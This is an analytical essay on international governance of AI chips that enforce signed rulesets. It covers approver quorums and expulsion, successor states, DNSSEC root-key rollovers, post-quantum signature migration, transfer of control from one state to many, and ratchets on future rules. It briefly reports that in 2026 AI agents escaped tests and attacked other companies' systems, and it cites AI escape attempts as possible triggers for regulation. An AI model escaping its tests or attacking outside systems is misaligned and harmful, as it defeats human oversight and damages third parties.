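In a 5-of-7 group, where five of the seven members must sign to approve a change, a member can't block its own expulsion alone but can with two allies. Barring the accused member from voting makes no difference if expulsion still requires five signatures, because only four members remain besides the accused and its allies.

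If the group can't expel a member by its own rules, the other governments could sign a new treaty without it. The American states did something similar in 1787. The Articles of Confederation required all 13 states to approve an amendment, so the convention wrote a new constitution that would take effect once nine states ratified it, but only in the states that had ratified. But a new treaty would not change the list on existing chips, which would still need the unwanted member's signature. The governments would have to manufacture new chips with a different list.

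### When a state splits

A chip identifies approvers only by their keys. If a state breaks up or has a coup, whoever controls the device that holds its private key gets the state's vote, whether or not they are the rightful government.

International practice is inconsistent on whether a successor state inherits its predecessor's seat. Russia took over the Soviet Union's seat on the UN Security Council in December 1991 by sending a letter, and no country formally objected. When Serbia and Montenegro tried to keep Yugoslavia's UN membership in 1992, other countries refused, and it joined as a new member eight years later. A ruleset that lasts three months would expire long before a dispute like that was settled.

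If both successors have a copy of the key, they can sign contradictory rulesets. To keep both rulesets from becoming valid, any two quorums must share at least one member that won't sign both. In a 4-of-7 group, two quorums may share just one member. If that member is the divided state, each successor could join a different quorum, and both rulesets would be valid. In a 5-of-7 group, two quorums share at least three members, so one divided state is not enough to make both rulesets valid.

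The other approvers could settle the matter by giving a new key to one successor or to both. If both got a vote, the group would have eight members. If it still required five signatures, the number of members needed to block a change would rise from three to four, and two quorums might share only two members. With ten members and five signatures, two quorums might share none. Any change in the group's size therefore has to include a decision about *k*, the number of signatures required.

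### A majority that removes the minority

Suppose any five of seven approvers can change who belongs to the group, and five of them expel the other two. If they still required five signatures, each would have a veto, so they might lower the number to four, which keeps roughly the same proportion. Four of the five could then expel another member and require three signatures out of four, and three of those four could expel one more. With three members left, the same proportion rounds up to all three signatures, so the expulsions stop because each member can block their own.

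Three governments would then control what seven had controlled at the start, without breaking any rule. Two of the governments that signed the first expulsion would later have been expelled themselves. A member that foresaw this might refuse to sign the first expulsion, but it would have to think several steps ahead.

Expulsion would also be harsher than losing a seat in an ordinary international organisation, because the expelled government's chips would still contain the group's public keys and need the group's updates. The government would have to either obey rules it could no longer vote on or let its chips lock down when their current ruleset expired. This would give it a strong reason to look for a way to break the controls.

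The group could slow this down by limiting itself to, for example, one expulsion every two years, which would give the remaining members time to see where the expulsions were leading.

### Should membership need more approvals than rules?

A bad membership change can be harder to undo than a bad rule change because it affects who can approve the correction. This is a good reason to require more signatures for membership changes.

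A signature requirement for changing the list of approvers works only if installing new firmware requires at least as many signatures. If changing the list takes six signatures but installing firmware takes five, five approvers can install firmware that ignores the list. In the earlier scheme, new firmware needed six of seven signatures and a change to the training cap needed four. Membership changes would need at least six.

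Each extra signature required also makes the group easier to paralyse. Suppose each of seven approvers has a 5% chance, independent of the others, of becoming permanently unable or unwilling to sign. The chance that the group can never change its membership again is then 0.4% if it needs five signatures, 4.4% if it needs six, and 30.2% if it needs all seven. A 30.2% risk seems far too high for a system that might run for decades, which is a strong reason not to require unanimity for membership changes, even if the approvers want it for rules. But if rules need unanimity and membership changes don't, the others can expel a member that vetoes a rule and then pass the rule, so the system can't both guarantee members a permanent veto and ensure that membership can always change.

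Six of seven looks like a reasonable compromise for adding and removing members, but replacing a member's key is often urgent. A member that still has its old key could use it to approve the new one, without six-of-seven approval. If a thief did this first, the real owner would lose its vote, so the chip should wait before accepting the new key to give the other approvers time to stop the change. The chip must not let fewer than six members assign a new key to a member that hasn't signed, because that would in effect expel the member.

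### The internet's root key

The root key of the internet's Domain Name System (DNS) has been changed twice, most recently in October 2026. DNS translates names, such as those of websites, into the numeric addresses that computers use. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that an attacker cannot substitute a false address unnoticed. Each level of the system authenticates the keys of the level below, but there is no level above the root to authenticate the root key. Resolvers, the machines that look up names for users, must therefore have the public root key in advance, as an AI chip would need the approvers' keys.

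ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages the root key through an affiliate that performs the IANA functions. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets out who must take part. The private key is kept inside tamper-resistant devices in guarded buildings. At a planned ceremony, three of seven "crypto officers" insert their cards to activate a device, and they must stay while it is on. No crypto officer may be affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that signs the rest of the root data. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which the policy prints, so the protection comes from the cards, the locked boxes and the people watching.

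Another key encrypts the backups. Seven other outsiders hold shares of it, and rebuilding it takes five of them. Routine use therefore needs fewer people than rare and dangerous use. Each shareholder must prove once a year that they still have their share. Nobody can prove in the same way that they have erased one, so the policy requires only that the destruction of old keys "reasonably ensures" that nothing remains.

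These officers have much less power than the approvers of an AI ruleset would have. They unlock the device but do not decide what it signs. One organisation operates the device, although the US government had considered a system in which several separate operators would each hold a share of the root key itself (a 2008 chart, *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, shows this design). The internet's experience is therefore good evidence about how to replace a key, but it provides little evidence about how rival governments would share one.

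### Two rollovers

Replacing the root key is called a rollover. ICANN first publishes the new public key alongside the old one and signs the list of both with the old key. A resolver that updates automatically must wait at least 30 days before accepting the new key, according to *Rolling the root key* (2026) by APNIC, the Asia-Pacific registry for internet addresses. Later, ICANN starts signing with the new key and revokes the old one. If a thief used a stolen root key to introduce a key of their own, the wait would give ICANN time to notice and revoke the stolen key.

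ICANN planned the first rollover for 11 October 2017 but postponed it because of confusing signals from resolvers, according to its *The Recent KSK Rollover* (2018). It made the change exactly a year later. ICANN's *First Root KSK Rollover Successfully Completed* (2018) reported minimal disruption and no problem serious enough to consider reversing the change.

The second rollover took much longer to arrange. ICANN explained in July 2026 that officers could attend ceremonies only remotely during the COVID-19 pandemic, and that a later upgrade to new devices meant generating another key. APNIC says root keys are meant to last about five years, but both of the keys ICANN has retired from signing lasted about eight. Approvers of AI rules who had to meet in person could face the same difficulty during a pandemic or a war, when they might need a change most. In a disaster, IANA's policy allows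 ICANN to sign further ahead than usual and lock the signatures away until they are due.

ICANN published the current key on 11 January 2025, and resolvers that update their keys automatically could trust it from 10 February. By July 2026, more than 95% of the resolvers that report their keys had adopted it. It began signing on 11 October 2026, 21 months after its publication. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), a notice from Japan's domain registry, JPRS, reports that ICANN announced four days later that the change had gone to plan. ICANN also said in the announcement that it had reports of affected systems and was checking whether the rollover was responsible. It is due to revoke the old key on 11 January 2027.

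The known problems were small. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, a German newsletter article, describes an administrator whose mail got stuck because servers with older versions of the Ubuntu operating system could no longer look up signed addresses. A user of an ASUS router found that its firmware contained only the old key. Google's and Cloudflare's public resolvers worked normally.

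In DNSSEC, a device such as the router that has never learned the new key can't check the current list, because the old key no longer signs it. Its owner has to install new software or enter the new key by hand. IANA's *DNSSEC Trust Anchors and Rollovers* advises operators to follow their supplier's instructions for this. An AI chip could not offer its owner that option, because the owner could enter a key of their own. Chips would instead need the complete chain of old lists, as in The Update Framework.

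Even if ICANN lost every copy of the root key, people could install a new one on their resolvers, but there would be no comparable fix for the chips if the approvers lost too many of their keys.

ICANN can safely wait 21 months because an outdated resolver mainly inconveniences its own users. An AI chip that still accepts approvals from an expelled government or a stolen key could endanger everyone else. Chips whose updates expire could switch much faster, since any chip that missed the change would stop working when its current update expired.

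### Replacing the signature algorithm

Both rollovers changed the key but kept the same signature algorithm, RSA. ICANN now plans to replace RSA with ECDSA, a newer algorithm with shorter signatures. ICANN's *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) schedules the change to start in the second quarter of 2027. The RSA and ECDSA root keys will both stay in place for about two years, and Domain Brief expects use of the RSA key to end in 2029.

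ICANN's security committee asked why the overlap had to last two years when resolvers that update their keys automatically need only 30 days. ICANN replied that some operators enter keys by hand or wait for their supplier's next software release, which can take months or years. The committee also suggested ending the overlap once measurements showed that enough resolvers were ready, instead of after a fixed time. ICANN declined because, during the first rollover, resolvers' reports had shown reliance on the old key falling, but traffic then gradually rose again.

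A resolver remains exposed to a flaw in RSA until the overlap ends and RSA is removed. It normally accepts an answer if either signature is valid, so an attacker needs to break only the weaker algorithm. Accepting either signature keeps old machines working. Requiring both would protect users from a flaw in one algorithm, but only on machines that support both algorithms.

These choices became more urgent on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased AI models. The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself and "have always existed". The companies did not name any algorithms and said the findings posed no immediate threat to the public. The findings do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics and are meant to withstand quantum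 computers. Both companies had planned to move to those standards in several years' time, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

Until then, the usual reason to expect older signatures to fail was a large quantum computer, and people could follow the progress toward building one. A mathematical discovery may come with no warning. Chips that stay in use for five or ten years should therefore be able to change their signature algorithm, and the approvers should not wait for proof that the old one is broken before approving a change.

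ICANN's plan, which predates the announcement, does not protect against quantum computers, which would break ECDSA as well as RSA. Signature size is one obstacle to choosing an algorithm that resists them. ICANN tries to keep DNS responses below 1,232 bytes, and a single signature in ML-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, takes at least 2,420 bytes. Even to fit RSA and ECDSA signatures into a response, ICANN will shorten another RSA key, which signs the everyday data, from 2,048 to 1,536 bits. Several people objected that this would weaken security for about three years. ICANN answered that each of these keys is exposed for only about 110 days, too short for anyone to break it with current capabilities. Because the December statement names no algorithms, outsiders can't tell whether that assumption is still safe.

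AI chips have no such size limit. Seven approvers could each sign an update twice, once with a mid-strength version of ML-DSA and once with SLH-DSA, another NIST standard that relies on hash functions instead of ML-DSA's lattice mathematics. The 14 signatures would add about 78 kilobytes to the update. An attacker would have to break both algorithms to forge an update.

Moving chips from an older algorithm would take four steps:

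1. The approvers use their old keys to sign firmware that can check both kinds of signature.
2. They issue a new list that gives each approver a second public key, for the new algorithm. The old and new keys both sign this list.
3. From then on, the chips require both signatures from each approver.
4. A later list removes the old keys.

Resharing can't replace any of these steps, because it keeps the same public key and therefore the same algorithm. Even a group that shares one key needs a way to change the public key on every chip.

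The chip also checks its firmware when it starts, using code and keys that its maker fixed in the hardware. If that code supports only the old signature algorithm, no update can fix it, and an attacker who can forge those signatures can replace the firmware regardless of what is on the list. The maker would have to build a post-quantum check into the chip from the beginning, as Dalrymple wanted.

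Every chip must also reach the third step before anyone can forge the old signatures. A chip that missed the update because it was in a warehouse can verify only the old signatures, so once those can be forged, it can't distinguish the approvers' new list from an attacker's. Somebody would have to update it under inspection at a trusted site or destroy it.

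## Moving control from one actor to many

One company or one government will probably control the first chips that can enforce a ruleset, because someone has to build them before any group of states is ready to run them. Dalrymple expected control to start narrow and widen later. Such a transfer works only if the original holder can no longer change the rules alone and the other members can check this for themselves. A government that kept a hidden way to change the rules would not need the other members' signatures. Even if it had honestly given up that power, its rivals would plan as if it hadn't unless someone could confirm it.

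### From commercial security to an international body

Petrie and colleagues sketch a route that starts with what companies and governments already want. AI developers want hardware that protects their models from theft, and the US government wants to know where exported chips are and who uses them. Early systems might use a custom network card as the guarantee processor for a whole server, with locks, seals and cameras in place of a tamper-proof enclosure. Governments could then require this equipment for running advanced models in certain countries.

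An incident might then persuade major governments to act together. Petrie and colleagues give as examples a serious case of malicious use, a model with superhuman hacking skills, or an AI system that tries to escape human control. Governments would first check one another's data centres with the equipment already there. An international body would later review the design and source code, take sample chips apart, monitor the factories and develop a new design that all sides had approved.

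The sketch does not specify who would hold the signing keys along the way. If chip makers kept them until the last stage, power would be divided roughly like this:

| Stage | Chip owner | Chip maker | Maker's home government | Other states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial security | Chooses what to prove and to whom | Signs all firmware | Can regulate the maker | Must trust the maker |
| Export requirement | Must prove certain things to keep its access | Signs all firmware | Decides what owners must prove | May host chips but have no say |
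| After an incident | Must give evidence to several governments | Signs all firmware | Can order the maker to change the firmware | A few receive evidence and inspect sites |
| International body | Follows jointly approved rules | Builds chips under outside supervision | Has one vote, perhaps with a veto | A few approve rules, and many may share a vote |

Other states would receive information well before they received any control. After an incident, they would be relying on equipment from a manufacturer that a rival state could command, when they trusted that rival least. Petrie and colleagues accept this arrangement only as a stopgap.

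The AI Diffusion Rule, the export rule the sketch relied on, is no longer in force, but part of the sketch did happen. In 2026, AI agents escaped from tests and attacked other companies' systems. Politicians in Washington and California then proposed shutdown powers, but these would go to their own officials and so strengthen a single government's control.

### An offer to share a million chips

Suppose country A controls a million AI chips, some of them in other countries, and the chips accept any ruleset that A has signed. A offers to share control with B, C, D and E, so that a new ruleset would need signatures from any four of the five. B now has to find out whether A could still change the rules alone.

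B would start with the new keys. The five would have to generate these themselves, separately or jointly, because resharing A's existing key would let A keep a copy. B also needs to know that C, D and E, rather than A's officials, hold the other keys.

Then every chip has to stop accepting A's old key. A chip could report which list of approvers it has installed, in a statement signed with its own key. Switching 99.5% of a million chips would not be enough, because the other 5,000, if they were as fast as H100s, could complete the 58-day training run in the earlier example of a hidden site. Inspectors who examined 600 of the million chips at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 5,000, but only if A had registered all its chips.

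The chips' statements could also be false. If the maker had kept copies of the chips' private keys, A could forge a statement for a chip that had never changed. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each party monitoring production should publish its own table of the devices' public keys, so outsiders can compare the tables. This would expose a device that A had secretly added, but not a copied private key. Only A's own maker monitored the production of the original million chips, so B can check future chips much better than the ones A is offering to share.

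A might also regain control through the maker's Secure Boot key. If a chip starts any firmware that its maker has signed, A could order the maker to sign a version that restores the old list. To prevent this, the hardware itself would have to require the group's signatures, and existing chips may not be able to do that.

B could ask A to try installing a harmless update on randomly chosen chips using only A's signature. Every chip should reject the update. The test would not reveal a second, secret key, which is one reason for the fully open design that *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) recommends. B's engineers would still have to compare real chips with the published design.

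### Factories and other switches

Even if all million chips passed, A's factories could make more with the old key inside. Aarne and Petrie propose locking production equipment to the approved design, so nobody can change it without a representative of the international body. Each major bloc would have an observer on site. Finished chips would go to randomly chosen testing centres and then to randomly chosen customers, making it hard for A to steer a compromised batch to its own data centres.

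Aarne and Petrie would also extensively test about one device in 1,000. This would detect a batch of 1,000 compromised chips 63% of the time and a batch of 5,000 more than 99% of the time. A batch of 100 would go undetected about 90% of the time. A hundred chips are too few to train a leading model, but they note that a single compromised device might be enough to steal such a model.

A might also share the ruleset while keeping another way to stop the chips:

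- If A alone issues operating licences, it can refuse to renew them.
- If chips prove their location by exchanging signals with A's servers, A can stop answering.
- In one version of Petrie and Aarne's network design, chips need an outside system's permission to exchange data, so whoever runs that system could prevent large training runs without turning off a single chip.

The group could reduce these risks by letting chips accept licences and location signals from several countries. Petrie and Aarne suggest that chips could also look up one another's keys in a stored table instead of requesting permission. Petrie and colleagues propose letting chips contact location servers anonymously, so that the operator could not single out a particular chip, but they acknowledge that the operator could refuse anonymous requests.

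### Why a government might agree or refuse

A may want its rivals to accept limits too. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse quote US Vice President JD Vance as saying he did not know whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable, because China might continue. If A's chips came under joint control, B might agree to put its own chips under the same rules.

Shared control might also help A sell chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a warning by the researcher Lennart Heim that even allies might avoid chips that another country could switch off. And if A expects to lose its lead, it can get better terms now than later.

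Speed is probably the best argument for a government to refuse to share control. A single government can act as soon as its own officials agree, whereas a group of five that requires four signatures has to wait for the fourth. Responsibility is also clearer with a single elected government, because voters know whom to blame if it shuts down a hospital's AI system by mistake, while five governments could blame one another. A government that gave up sole control would also have to accept that the other four could pass a rule against its wishes, so it would probably demand a veto.

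Gomes argues that control by a single actor is too easy to abuse. A government could use it to watch legitimate researchers, protect favoured companies or deny computing power to its opponents. Gomes wants no single government, company or regulator to control enforcement, and wants the legal mandate for enforcement to lapse unless the responsible bodies renew it. Gomes also cites a comparison with the locks on nuclear weapons that require several authorised people to agree. Those locks protect against a rogue officer, but the people all serve the same government, and a group of AI approvers would also have to protect against a rogue government.

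An accountable government may well be the better choice for stopping an attack within minutes, but it is a much worse choice for writing rules that its rivals must obey for years. A could give up the power to write rules and keep only the power to impose a brief pause, though the other members would have to accept that A could still impose that pause alone.

### Promise, date or irreversible update

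A could promise to share control later. This requires little of A at first, but A keeps the only working key, and its next government may refuse to honour the promise.

If the transfer is set for a fixed date, it will happen unless someone stops it. For example, each chip could store both the old and new lists of approvers and switch to the new one on 1 January 2031. A could still sign an update in 2030 that cancelled the switch, unless the chips already required the others' consent for that. The new group would also have to be ready by the switch date, or the chips would require approval that the group could not yet give.

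With an irreversible update, the chips would install the new list immediately and reject the old one permanently. B would then depend only on the chips and the checks, not on A's good intentions. But A could not take control back if the group deadlocked or somebody stole four of the keys. A could limit this risk by moving 10,000 chips first and watching how the group handled them for six months.

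The United States has twice given up a dominant position in a global communications system, both times without an irreversible technical step. It let its role in internet naming expire on a set date, and it kept a promise to renegotiate its control of satellite communications.

### Internet names, 1998 to 2016

Until 2016, the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) oversaw the internet's root zone, the master list of endings such as .com and .org. ICANN managed the list under a contract with NTIA, and Verisign published it. Verisign needed the US government's permission for every change, even though the government did not hold the root key.

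According to ICANN (2016), the government had planned since 1998 to leave this role. It began the final step in March 2014, when NTIA asked ICANN to develop a plan with companies, engineers, governments and civil society groups. The contract was due to end in September 2015, but NTIA extended it by a year because the plan was not ready.

ICANN and Verisign then rehearsed the new arrangement for 90 days, running a system without NTIA in parallel with the real one. The last steps came quickly, according to NTIA's *Quarterly Report on the Transition of the Stewardship* (2016):

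- 1 October 2016: the contract with ICANN expired, and new bylaws intended to make ICANN more accountable took effect.
- 20 October: NTIA released Verisign from the duty to ask permission for changes.
- 24 October: a direct contract between ICANN and Verisign took effect.

The US government therefore kept a legal power to block changes for 19 days after the main contract ended. This power was separate from the contract, so checking only the contract would not have revealed it.

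Senator Ted Cruz led an effort in Congress to stop the transfer (Henderson 2016, *18 Years in the Making*), and four state attorneys general sued. The day before the contract ended, a federal court in Galveston, Texas, refused to intervene, according to Light Reading's *GOP Fails to Block Transfer of Net-Naming Operation*. The expiry date helped supporters, who only had to wait, while opponents needed a new law or a court order. But the earlier extension shows how weak an expiry date can be when the party giving up power can move it.

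Outsiders could check the result fairly easily because the contracts and the root zone are public. But the power went to ICANN, a single organisation, rather than to a group of governments that each held a key. According to IANA, an ICANN affiliate took over the work with the same staff. ICANN and Verisign are American organisations, so US courts and Congress still have authority over them. The US government gave up its formal veto but kept a seat on the committee through which governments advise ICANN.

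The approvers of AI chip updates could rehearse in the same way, by signing trial updates together for three months while the old key still controlled the chips in use. They could not rely on the same public scrutiny, because most AI chips are in private buildings.

### Intelsat, 1964 to 1973

Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network, is closer to the thought experiment because several states shared the votes. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) proposes it as a model for a joint project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches the most capable people at almost all economically useful mental work.

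The United States could have built the network alone. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created for the purpose, had ordered the first satellite before other countries signed the interim agreement in August 1964. But the US government wanted a diplomatic victory over the Soviet Union, and it needed other countries to accept ground stations and reserve radio frequencies.

Each country's votes depended on its expected use of the system. The original quotas gave the United States 61% of the votes. (Forethought gives 60.1%, which does not fit the rest of its account.) Countries that joined later could receive at most 17% in total, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. The US share could therefore fall to 0.83 × 61% = 50.6%, just above its guaranteed minimum of 50.5%.

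For 14 kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5 percentage points of the vote. These decisions included the choice of satellite, budgets, charges, contracts and launches, according to the treaty text from FCDO (1966), the British foreign ministry. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 points together, so at least one European country had to agree. If a dispute over certain decisions lasted 60 days, the requirement dropped to 8.5 points. The Europeans, with 30.5% of the original votes, could therefore delay those decisions but not block them if the other three voted with the United States.

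In 1964, the United States could not make the most important decisions alone, but no other group could outvote it. COMSAT also managed the system.

The interim agreement was made "pending the working out of definitive arrangements", according to its preamble, printed in Tractatenblad (1966), the Dutch treaty series. Negotiations on the permanent agreement began in February 1969 and ended in May 1971. It took effect on 12 February 1973 and capped the US share at 40%, however much the country used the system. COMSAT's management role ended after a transition that lasted until 1979.

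| Transfer | Commitment | Main change | End of the remaining separate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet names | 1998 | 1 October 2016 | 20 October 2016 (approval of changes) |
| Intelsat | August 1964 | 12 February 1973 | 1979 (management) |

The United States could have blocked the new agreement by not joining. According to the United Nations' *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the countries that joined had to hold at least two-thirds of the old quotas, and the United States alone held more than half. The United States kept its promise, although nobody could have forced it to.

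According to Forethought, Washington knowingly gave up later influence in exchange for speed and early control. It expected its technical lead to shrink, and the decisions it cared about most came first. By 1969, well before Washington's vote share fell, the network covered the world with the type of satellite Washington wanted.

Intelsat is weaker evidence for AI than it first appears, because its promise of shared control took eight and a half years to fulfil. In a similar period, a country that controlled the rules on AI chips might gain so large a lead that it no longer needed its partners. Forethought acknowledges that the United States would have less reason to accept a similar deal if it expected its dominance to grow, and that AI matters more to armed forces than communications satellites did. But it also points out that the United States depends more on allies for AI than it did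 for satellites, especially on TSMC in Taiwan and ASML in the Netherlands.

A later proposal, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, also draws on Intelsat. It aims to keep the leading country from becoming a dictatorship and to avoid locking in major decisions where possible. These aims could conflict for AI chips, because an irreversible update would restrain that country better than a promise but would be harder to correct.

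### What smaller states would get

The US government kept the first Intelsat negotiations small because it expected developing countries to want one vote each and feared that the Soviet Union would delay any talks at the United Nations. The small group made agreement quicker, but the countries that joined later could together hold at most 17% of the votes.

Voting by computing power would be even more lopsided. Gomes cites 2025 figures from Epoch AI that give the United States about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China about 15%, leaving 10% for all other countries. If the approvers capped the US share at 40%, as Intelsat did, and divided the rest in proportion, China would have 36% and all other countries together 24%. The United States and China could then pass any measure that needed two-thirds of the votes without any other country's support.

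As an alternative, Aarne and Petrie suggest giving smaller states one collective vote. If 30 of them formed a bloc that signed only when 20 agreed, any 11 could prevent it from signing. Where a rule change needs only five of seven signatures, the other members could proceed without the bloc, but under unanimity those 11 states could block every rule change worldwide, an arrangement the major powers would probably reject. A bloc would also force countries with different interests to share one signature. For example, a country with many rented AI chips may want looser rules than a neighbour with none.

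Smaller states could also help check the chips. Gomes proposes that bodies such as the African Union, ASEAN and Mercosur verify compliance in their own regions and handle disputes. Countries could pool their experts in consortia modelled on the regional registries that distribute internet addresses. Without such bodies, Gomes warns, poorer countries would get a system they "can use but cannot govern". Checking is a smaller role than approving rules, and smaller states would do most of it in their own regions. They would gain more if their inspectors could also examine the major powers' chips.

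### Commitments without a central rule-maker

States might avoid much of this bargaining by restricting their own chips. Petrie and colleagues describe binding commitments, in which an owner puts its chips under a ruleset that it cannot remove for a fixed period. Other parties can verify that the commitment is in place. One state could commit its chips on condition that another did the same, and neither would control the other's chips.

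To avoid a sudden end, each side could renew well before its commitment expired. With 12-month commitments renewed six months early, B would have six months' warning if A decided to leave. The two sides could also take turns committing 100,000 chips at a time. If B failed to match A's first batch, A would have committed only a tenth of its million chips.

Petrie and colleagues think a system that mainly verifies, perhaps with binding commitments but without forced updates, may best achieve the aims of the original flexHEG idea, such as not making owners report to an authority. It would also avoid disputes over votes. But, like verification alone, it would work poorly in an emergency.

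It would not remove the need for trusted signers either. If someone found a flaw in a ruleset that A had locked in for 12 months, somebody would have to be able to sign a repair, and that signer might also be able to cancel the commitment. If the signer were a chip maker under A's authority, B would again have to check whether A could act alone.

### Countries that can make their own chips

No signature rule can stop a country from building new chips without a guarantee processor. Petrie and colleagues see this as a gradual way out of even the strictest agreement. If A made 50,000 such chips a month, it would need 20 months to replace its million controlled ones. But after three days it would have 5,000, enough for the 58-day training run described above. Others would have time to react if A were replacing all its controlled chips, but perhaps not if it wanted only enough for a single forbidden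 project. Monitoring the factories would give them more warning, because an advanced chip takes months to make.

The group also cannot use its signatures to set the threshold for which new chips must have guarantee processors. Aarne and Petrie expect countries to renegotiate this threshold continually, because a chip-producing state could ignore it.

They point out that no country currently has a complete supply chain for frontier chips, and suggest that governments could deliberately keep it that way. A country that wanted to leave would then need help from others to make replacements. The Netherlands, for example, would have far more influence through ASML than through a share of a collective vote. But the United States and China would have to remain dependent on foreign suppliers for a technology they consider vital, and both have spent heavily to escape that dependence.

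For the first few years, a state could leave the group without making its own chips. A's million chips are about 5% of the 20.2 million frontier chips in Epoch AI's count, and older chips would not contain the new controls. Aarne and Petrie propose registering the older chips and trying to retrofit some. A government that disliked the group's rules could move its work to the chips that weren't retrofitted until those became too slow to compete, which Aarne and Petrie estimate would take about three to four years.

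## Limits on what future rules can do

A government would have less reason to keep its work on older chips if it knew that no future rule could forbid certain uses of the new ones. If an owner keeps a chip for five years and each ruleset lasts three months, the owner will install 20 rulesets but can read only the first before buying. If each ruleset has a 1% chance of forbidding something a hospital depends on, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 will.

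The approvers could promise to leave hospitals alone, but they or later governments could change their minds. Dalrymple therefore wanted updates that could permanently narrow what later updates may do. The owner could then rely on those limits without having to predict how the approvers will behave.

Designers have three ways to build such a promise:

- A content restriction bars certain kinds of rule from all later rulesets. For example, it might bar any rule that makes a chip report to an authority.
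- A ratchet lets rules move in only one direction, so that a cap on training could rise but never fall, or the reverse.
- A baseline ruleset always allows certain computations, whatever the current ruleset contains and even after it has expired.

A limit on future rules generally needs some code or circuitry on the chip that no update can replace. Otherwise, the people who approve updates could remove the limit. But this also means that no update can fix mistakes in that code or circuitry. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that flaws in the security features of AI chips could mean replacing millions of chips. At $30,000 each, replacing a million would cost $30 billion.

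### Restricting what a ruleset may contain

To enforce a content restriction, a chip has to work out whether a new ruleset breaks it. Petrie and colleagues say this requires rules written in a formal language, in which every term has an exact meaning, and a bottom layer of firmware that nobody can update and that checks each ruleset before installing it.

A chip can easily check a restriction on a single number. For example, it can reject any ruleset that sets the training cap below 10^23 FLOP. But the approvers could leave the cap alone and require a year-long safety test for every run above 10^20 FLOP. To prevent that, the restriction would have to cover every rule that could make training impractical.

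A ban on "phoning home", or sending information back to an authority, is harder to define. Suppose the bottom layer rejects any ruleset that makes a chip send data out. The approvers could still write a rule that slows the chip to 1% of its speed unless the owner loads a certificate, and then issue certificates only to owners who file weekly reports. Owners would then have to report even though the chip itself sends nothing. A ban broad enough to prevent this would probably also prevent ordinary operating licences, which work in the same way. Without some form of expiry, the approvers couldn't force anyone to update.

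The language used to write the rules must be able to express rules that nobody has thought of yet, but simple enough for people to work out what counts as a backdoor or a kill switch. Petrie and colleagues conclude that restrictions on what rules can contain are most likely infeasible in early versions. Aarne and Petrie add that a ban on rules that favour or harm particular states, which might be the restriction states want most, is very hard to define precisely.

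Dalrymple is more optimistic about the software. He cites HACMS, a 2013–2017 project of the US military research agency DARPA, as evidence that engineers can write programs with no exploitable bugs. They do this through formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification. He expects AI to make such proofs take much less work. Formal verification is a good answer to the worry that the permanent layer will contain bugs, but it helps less with the problem of definition, because a program can meet its specification perfectly even if the specification leaves out the weekly reports.

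Hardware can enforce some limits without a written specification. For example, no ruleset can trigger a flexHEG device's self-destruct circuit, because the circuit is separate from the guarantee processor. A data diode likewise stops a ruleset from sending data out through the link where it is installed. Dalrymple's requirement that no update should ever expose an owner's data probably depends more on physical choices like these than on checking the text of rules. However, wiring can block only actions that depend on a particular connection, so it can't prevent unfair rules.

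Petrie and colleagues also doubt that the people who approve rules would limit which ones they could approve later, even if engineers made this possible. The approvers would have most reason to do so at the start, when they still need buyers and other governments to accept the chips, but that is also when the technology would be least ready.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a legal substitute, in which states commit to using the system only against genuine threats to international security and write protections into their laws or even their constitutions. A later government could repeal these protections, which makes them less credible than a permanent layer but also lets that government correct a mistake.

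### Rules that can move in only one direction

A system that lets rules change in only one direction is easier to build, and one that only lets them loosen takes almost no work to build. Aarne and Petrie point out that if updates are voluntary, owners will install only those that give them more options, so the rules that bind them can only loosen. This protects owners from new reporting requirements, but it also lets them ignore a fix to a ruleset that fails to block what it should.

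A tightening ratchet needs forced updates, because owners would ignore stricter rules if they could. It also needs a permanent check that each new ruleset forbids everything the old one did. The chip can check a new cap by comparing two numbers, but when rulesets are programs, no general method can decide whether one forbids everything another does.

A chip could avoid comparing new rulesets with old ones by keeping the old ones and checking each computation against all of them. Under a tightening ratchet, it would run a computation only if every ruleset allowed it, and under a loosening ratchet, if any of them did. The permanent layer would only have to combine the results, which is much simpler than understanding the rules. But a loophole in version 1 would stay open permanently under a loosening ratchet, and a bug that blocked harmless work would permanently block it under a tightening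 one.

Take a cap of 10^25 FLOP, and suppose researchers discover that a new technique makes training runs of 10^24 FLOP dangerous.

With a loosening ratchet, the approvers cannot lower the cap, even if all seven agree within an hour. They can only ask owners to stop or use powers outside the chips, such as court orders. With a tightening ratchet, they can cut the cap to 10^23, with the same update delay as for any other rule, but the cap stays there for good even if the alarm turns out to be false. Smaller cuts would also be permanent, so if the approvers halved the cap after each alarm, ten false alarms would reduce it from 10^25 to about 10^22 FLOP. Approvers who understood this would hesitate and lose some of the speed they wanted.

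A ratchet that only lets rules tighten protects against thieves who want looser ones. Even with all seven private keys, they could not permit a forbidden training run, but they could forbid everything that is still allowed.

A 72-hour emergency restriction is incompatible with either ratchet, because it tightens the rules when it begins and loosens them when it lapses. The designers could exempt such restrictions, but then three approvers could still stop work for three days in every 30. Expiry also undermines a loosening ratchet. If chips lock down when their ruleset expires, the approvers can impose a lockdown by not signing a new ruleset.

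Aarne and Petrie describe a situation where a loosening ratchet might suit a crisis. A major incident could convince governments that advanced AI is dangerous without showing how dangerous. They might then start with chips that block every computation above a moderate number of FLOP, and add exceptions as they learned which kinds of work were safe. These chips would first go to data centres that run a few approved models. Research would move to the new chips later, after a pause.

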